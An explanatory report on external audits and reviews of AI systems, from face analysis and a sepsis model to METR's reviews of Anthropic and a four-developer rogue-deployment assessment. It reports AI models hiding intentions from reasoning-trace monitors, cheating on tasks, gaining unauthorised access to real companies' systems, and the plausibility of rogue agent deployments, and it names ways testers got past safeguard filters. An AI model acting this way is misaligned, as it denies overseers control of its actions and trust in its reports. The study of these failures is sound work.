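A customer can often get a correction faster than a government can. The invented hospital could write the 2% miss limit into its contract, name the safety body as the evaluator, and withhold payment while a serious finding is open. This works when the customer matters to the company. One small hospital has little influence over the developer of a popular chatbot, but a national government buying for all its hospitals has a lot. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence.

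Insurers have a direct interest in finding faults, since they pay for the consequences. An AI insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that fixes the faults the insurer finds. However, some insurers have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer those requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Insurance is less useful for preventing the worst disasters, because an insurer pays nothing beyond the policy's limit and so has no financial interest in preventing further harm.

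Lawsuits can cost far more than the fines in SB 315, but they usually come after someone has been hurt, and the injured person must show that the system caused the harm. The new frontier laws give people few new grounds to sue. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private individuals from suing under their frontier laws. California's earlier law has no such express bar, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation. People can still sue under older law, and SB 315 leaves those remedies in place.

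### The dispute over mandatory audits

The main argument for mandatory audits is that voluntary ones miss the developers who most need them. A careless company can decline an audit, while a careful one pays for it and delays its release as its rivals carry on. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them.

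Opponents can reply that a compulsory audit may create unwarranted trust, because customers might treat a report about a company's procedures as proof that its model is safe. That risk is a good reason for a report to state its scope and level of assurance prominently, but it exists with voluntary audits too.

Cost is the most common objection. A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis of an early version of AB 1405 records the Business Software Alliance's concern that audits are expensive and the auditing industry is still developing. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running that year's version of the auditor scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The price of an audit would burden a start-up, but SB 315 exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits. For the rest,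 a $1 million audit costs less than 0.2% of revenue. Illinois also charges the large developers for administering the law. The time senior engineers spend answering the auditor's questions may be the larger expense.

The objection that standards are immature is more serious. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist yet for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Supporters can answer that standards usually grow out of practice, as they did with boilers, and that Illinois has left about 18 months between the law's signing and the start of audits. Until standards exist, though, legislators should be cautious about attaching heavy penalties to an auditor's opinion. SB 315's modest fines are easier to defend as a form of this caution than as a deterrent.

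Evaluators are also scarce. If every large developer must have an audit each year, the few existing organisations may rush the work, or firms without the expertise may take it on. The steady work created by a legal requirement should encourage evaluators to hire and train people, but training takes years. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at several levels and letting small specialists work together on one audit. Accountancy firms could supply more people quickly, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. Accountants know how to test a company's controls, but would need outside help to judge whether a model can deceive its monitors.

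The last objection is that audits will turn into box-ticking, and SB 315 is vulnerable to this. The developer writes its own framework and the state can fine it for breaking that framework, so a vague one is safest for the developer. If the invented company promised only to "monitor performance for dialysis patients", it could pass every year while missing 8% of their dangerous orders, whereas a promise to miss no more than 2% would put it at risk of a fine.

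Publication provides some protection, because outsiders can compare developers' frameworks, and a developer that weakens its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, similar to the body that oversees American financial auditors. That would address lax auditing, but it wouldn't stop developers from committing to too little in their frameworks. To prevent that, legislators or a regulator would have to set at least some of the limits themselves and publish them before developers write their frameworks.

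## What completed reviews found and changed

Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028, so the reviews completed so far are mostly ones that developers invited, plus a few that they couldn't prevent. These reviews found many problems, but it is much harder to find a case in which the developer corrected the problem and someone outside the company checked the correction.

### Face analysis: the failure, the correction and the retest

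In 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Like any customer, they could only send queries. They used 1,270 photographs of members of six national parliaments. No law or standard limited the error rate, so they compared error rates across groups. Each product misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

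The researchers told the companies the results before publishing them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) then repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
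| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions that performed better. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, scored about the same in 2018 as those three had in 2017. This suggests that the publicity pushed the named companies to act, though five companies are a small sample and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017.

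The retest also put IBM's new error rate for darker-skinned women at 17%, well above the figure of about 3.5% that IBM had measured on a similar set of photographs it assembled itself. Different photographs and settings may explain some of the gap, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have expected a far better product.

The weak point is the reuse of the photographs, which show public officials. A company could have collected the same images and tuned its product to them.

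Amazon disputed the audit's results. In June 2020 it paused police use of its face-recognition service, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Both announcements came during mass protests over policing in the United States, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

### A sepsis model tested on a hospital's own records

Epic, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital already had the model's scores and its own records of who fell ill, so they could run the test without Epic's weights or training data.

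They compared the model with Epic's own claim, an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. They measured 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. At the alert threshold they studied, the results were:

- Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%.
- The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine roughly eight flagged patients to find one case.
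- The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the cases in which an alert could have helped most.

Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair point about how to use the product, but it also implies that the published accuracy may not hold at a hospital that installs the model as supplied. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own data first. STAT had also been investigating the model, so the overhaul can't be credited to Wong and colleagues alone. Their study covers only the old version, so it can't show whether the overhaul worked.

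### Google DeepMind's safety case

The two earlier reviews measured errors. A review published in April 2026 instead examined an argument, Google DeepMind's public safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Its reasoning was that a scheming model would need two abilities, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them:

- stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans
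- situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to assess the argument.

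The first problem was that the main claim did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They chose a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. A different definition could have changed the verdict. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also notes that the claim was unclear about harm from honest mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

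The safety case didn't describe the system precisely either. "The model" could mean Gemini alone or Gemini with tools, long-term memory and safety filters. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Gmail and Google Cloud. A model that can change Android's code needs very different safety evidence from one that summarises research papers.

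The main assumption had little support. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do the same. It labelled its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that argued by analogy.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks. CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample, but Knight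 Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers thought the test results were moderate evidence that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the two abilities in real use.

Google DeepMind has made no known change in response, and nobody has reviewed a second version. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research. If they had worked more closely with the company, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing descriptions before doing most of the review.

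### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR had much more contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR checks whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly and whether the reasoning is sound, and says whether it agrees with the conclusion.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), took about ten weeks. It covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

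One assumption concerned reasoning traces. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its trace and still act on them. Anyone who monitors the traces would then be too confident. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the traces was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

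This is probably the best example of how an outside question can help, because Anthropic's first answer was wrong even though the company apparently hadn't been hiding anything from METR. To check Anthropic's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

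An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The difference isn't the number of issues corrected, because some of those in the published version were new. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic suggested steps to reduce the pressure on reasoning traces in future models, and METR called those steps promising.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

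METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model and took about three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objections were that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

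METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though METR's setup and checks for cheating differed between the two. Anthropic also disclosed privately that one of its experiments on hidden sabotage had a flawed method and had probably overstated the model's ability to sabotage covertly. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

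After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that the report had not said clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR checked this correction by reading the new draft, which changed the argument but left the model the same. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100% of use. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic did so.

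### A survey with one answer missing

The next review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research, especially AI research. Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. The survey's title and wording also suggested that the company expected to rule the danger out.

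Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, then stated in its report that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant fault.

Even if all 16 answers had been clear, they would have been weak evidence. If 17% of staff thought the model had reached the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

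METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use.

The review ran from 6 March to 27 April. METR then published two versions of its review, one covering the report as it stood and one covering the report as METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The second version drops the complaint about the miscounted answer. In the terms used for the dose checker, METR closed the finding based on a promised correction. METR was open about this and said it would publish again if the final changes affected its opinion.

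### Eleven weeks of internal data

By the autumn of 2026 METR had much deeper access. It used about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

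METR used the same access to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

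Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify redacting almost anything about why progress is fast. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where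 it stood against its safety policy.

### An incident found while preparing for a review

Anthropic found one serious problem before METR had examined anything. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 records of what its models did, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

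In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

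The fourth incident was found because someone had to assemble complete records for an outsider. The first search had relied on AI agents, as did the second stage of the wider search. An outside check of a random sample of the 481 million transcripts would make the clean result more convincing.

### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

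METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, rather than testing the companies against a fixed limit. It considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

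The report lists no corrections that companies made as a result. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If that exercise uses the same questions, it will show whether the risk has changed. It will be harder to tell whether the first report contributed to any change, because models and safeguards change quickly.

### Testing by the British and American institutes

The UK and US government institutes first tested a model together in 2024. Their joint report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. In most cases, the US institute got past the built-in safeguards it tested. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

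Later work dealt more with correcting faults. The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to models with some protections removed. According to OpenAI, the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed faults in the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and trained its monitoring software on the attacks. The institute then tested the strengthened safeguards. OpenAI also says that it took no more than one business day to fix the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

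Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. The testers got past the filters by disguising harmful requests in code or by falsely stating that a person had already reviewed them. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says one attack, which worked on many different requests, led it to redesign the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

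This is close to the full round of testing, correction and retesting, and the changes affected the systems' behavior. However, the accounts of the 2025 work come from the companies and don't include how often the same attacks succeeded before and after the corrections, so an outsider can't judge how much safer the systems became.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two from METR and one from another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents had behaved. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They were reconstructing an event, so they had no requirement to test against.

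The researchers had so much material that AI agents did much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reported. He also said the field lacks good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

In six days, a person can check only a small share of an agent's summaries against the original messages. The findings are most reliable where the researchers quoted or reread the original records, and least reliable where they had to conclude that something was absent. No correction is publicly known to have followed from the review itself, and nobody has repeated it.

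### The cases side by side

| Review | Access and time | Main finding | What the developer changed | Outside retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Queries; two tests, in 2017 and 2018 | Errors of 21–35% for darker-skinned women | New versions of all three products | Yes, on the same photographs |
| Sepsis model | One hospital's scores and records, covering about ten months | Missed 67% of cases | Overhauled the model | Not in this study |
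| Google DeepMind's safety case | Published documents; four person-months | Undefined terms and an unsupported main assumption | Nothing known | No |
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, answers, one interview; ten weeks | A wrong answer about training pressure | Revised its report and suggested steps for later models | METR read the revised report |
| METR on Opus 4.6, sabotage | Unredacted report and answers; three weeks | Too little analysis of whether the model recognised tests | Revised its arguments | METR read the revised draft |
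| METR on Opus 4.6, research | Survey questions and internal documents; seven weeks | A weak survey with one miscounted answer | METR expected a correction | Not at publication |
| METR on Anthropic's acceleration | Internal data and interviews; 11 weeks | The public report understated the acceleration | Promised its own analysis | No |
| METR on four developers | Internal models and private information; one-month window | Small rogue deployments were plausible | Nothing known | Similar exercise planned |
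| UK and US institutes, 2025 | Unreleased safeguards and models; months | Ways past the safeguards | Several fixes and a redesign | Yes for OpenAI's safeguards, by its own account |
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site | An account of the agents' behaviour, with stated gaps | Nothing known to follow from the review | No |

### What counts as a verified correction

The face-analysis audit provides the clearest verified correction, because the same outside evaluators measured the same failure before and after the correction, and both numbers are public. The UK institute's work with OpenAI is probably a comparable case, but readers must rely on the company's own account of the result.

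METR's reviews, by contrast, led Anthropic to revise its reports, and METR confirmed the revisions. These corrections matter because other people rely on the reports. But a company can resolve a complaint about a claim by weakening the claim, without changing the system. Suppose the invented company writes that its dose checker catches every opioid overdose, and the safety body finds that it misses 3%. The company could retrain the model to catch the rest or change "every" to "97%". Either would make the statement true, but only retraining would protect patients. A tracker should therefore record corrections to the system separately from corrections to its description.

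METR also dropped some issues because of information that Anthropic shared privately. For example, it had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused fewer tasks related to safety research than earlier models did. Anthropic explained the cause, and METR was satisfied. METR received more than a promise, but other researchers can't examine the explanation.

Epic's overhaul shows why changing a product isn't enough to close a finding. Training the model on each hospital's own data could help a lot, but it also gives every hospital a slightly different model. A good result from one retest in Michigan would therefore reveal little about how the model performs at a hospital in Texas.

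Some developers may have made changes without announcing them. Google DeepMind may have rewritten its internal safety case after reading the criticism, and the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report may have tightened their monitoring. But unless a company discloses its changes, other developers can't learn from them and nobody outside the company can check them.

### Which reviews the public gets to see

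Published reviews are the ones that developers allowed or could not prevent. Developers could not prevent the face-analysis reviews, because anyone could buy access to the products, or the Michigan review, because the hospital already had its own records. Most reviews of unreleased AI models need the developer's consent, and the developer can withdraw it or restrict the result at several points.

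In METR's four-company exercise, any company could leave without public notice before it had approved its non-public information for the report. All four stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left after seeing a harsh private draft. METR also writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and is unusually open about these compromises.

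Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of Opus 4.6. It could still veto a shorter October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the company's internal report. There is no sign that it ever used the veto. In the Opus 4.6 reviews, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one never appeared.

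In November 2025, OpenAI described stricter terms, under which it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract treats both the output of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by it might be unable to explain why a report was missing.

Even occasional blocking can distort the public record. If 10 of 20 reviews find serious faults, and developers block 6 of those but none of the favourable ones, the public sees 14 reviews. Only 4 of them (29%) report serious faults, compared with 50% of all 20.

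Evaluators' terms have been improving. The six METR researchers now working inside Anthropic have an agreement that lets them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The reports from OpenAI's November agreements have not yet come out. But as evaluators see more, developers have more to redact. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which used only its internal report, but removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, which drew on 11 weeks of data.

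Reviews that developers can't prevent have a different bias, because researchers tend to test products they already suspect and journals are more likely to publish striking failures than dull successes. Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis cases, but that rate is therefore a poor guide to medical models in general. Companies also risk more criticism by being open. Google DeepMind received detailed public criticism because it had published its argument, and a company that published nothing would have avoided this.

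Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials going unpublished when their results were disappointing. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling patients. Evaluators could likewise list each review publicly on the day it starts, with the developer's name, the question and the expected date of the report. Developers could still redact secrets, but anyone could check the list to see whether a report was missing.
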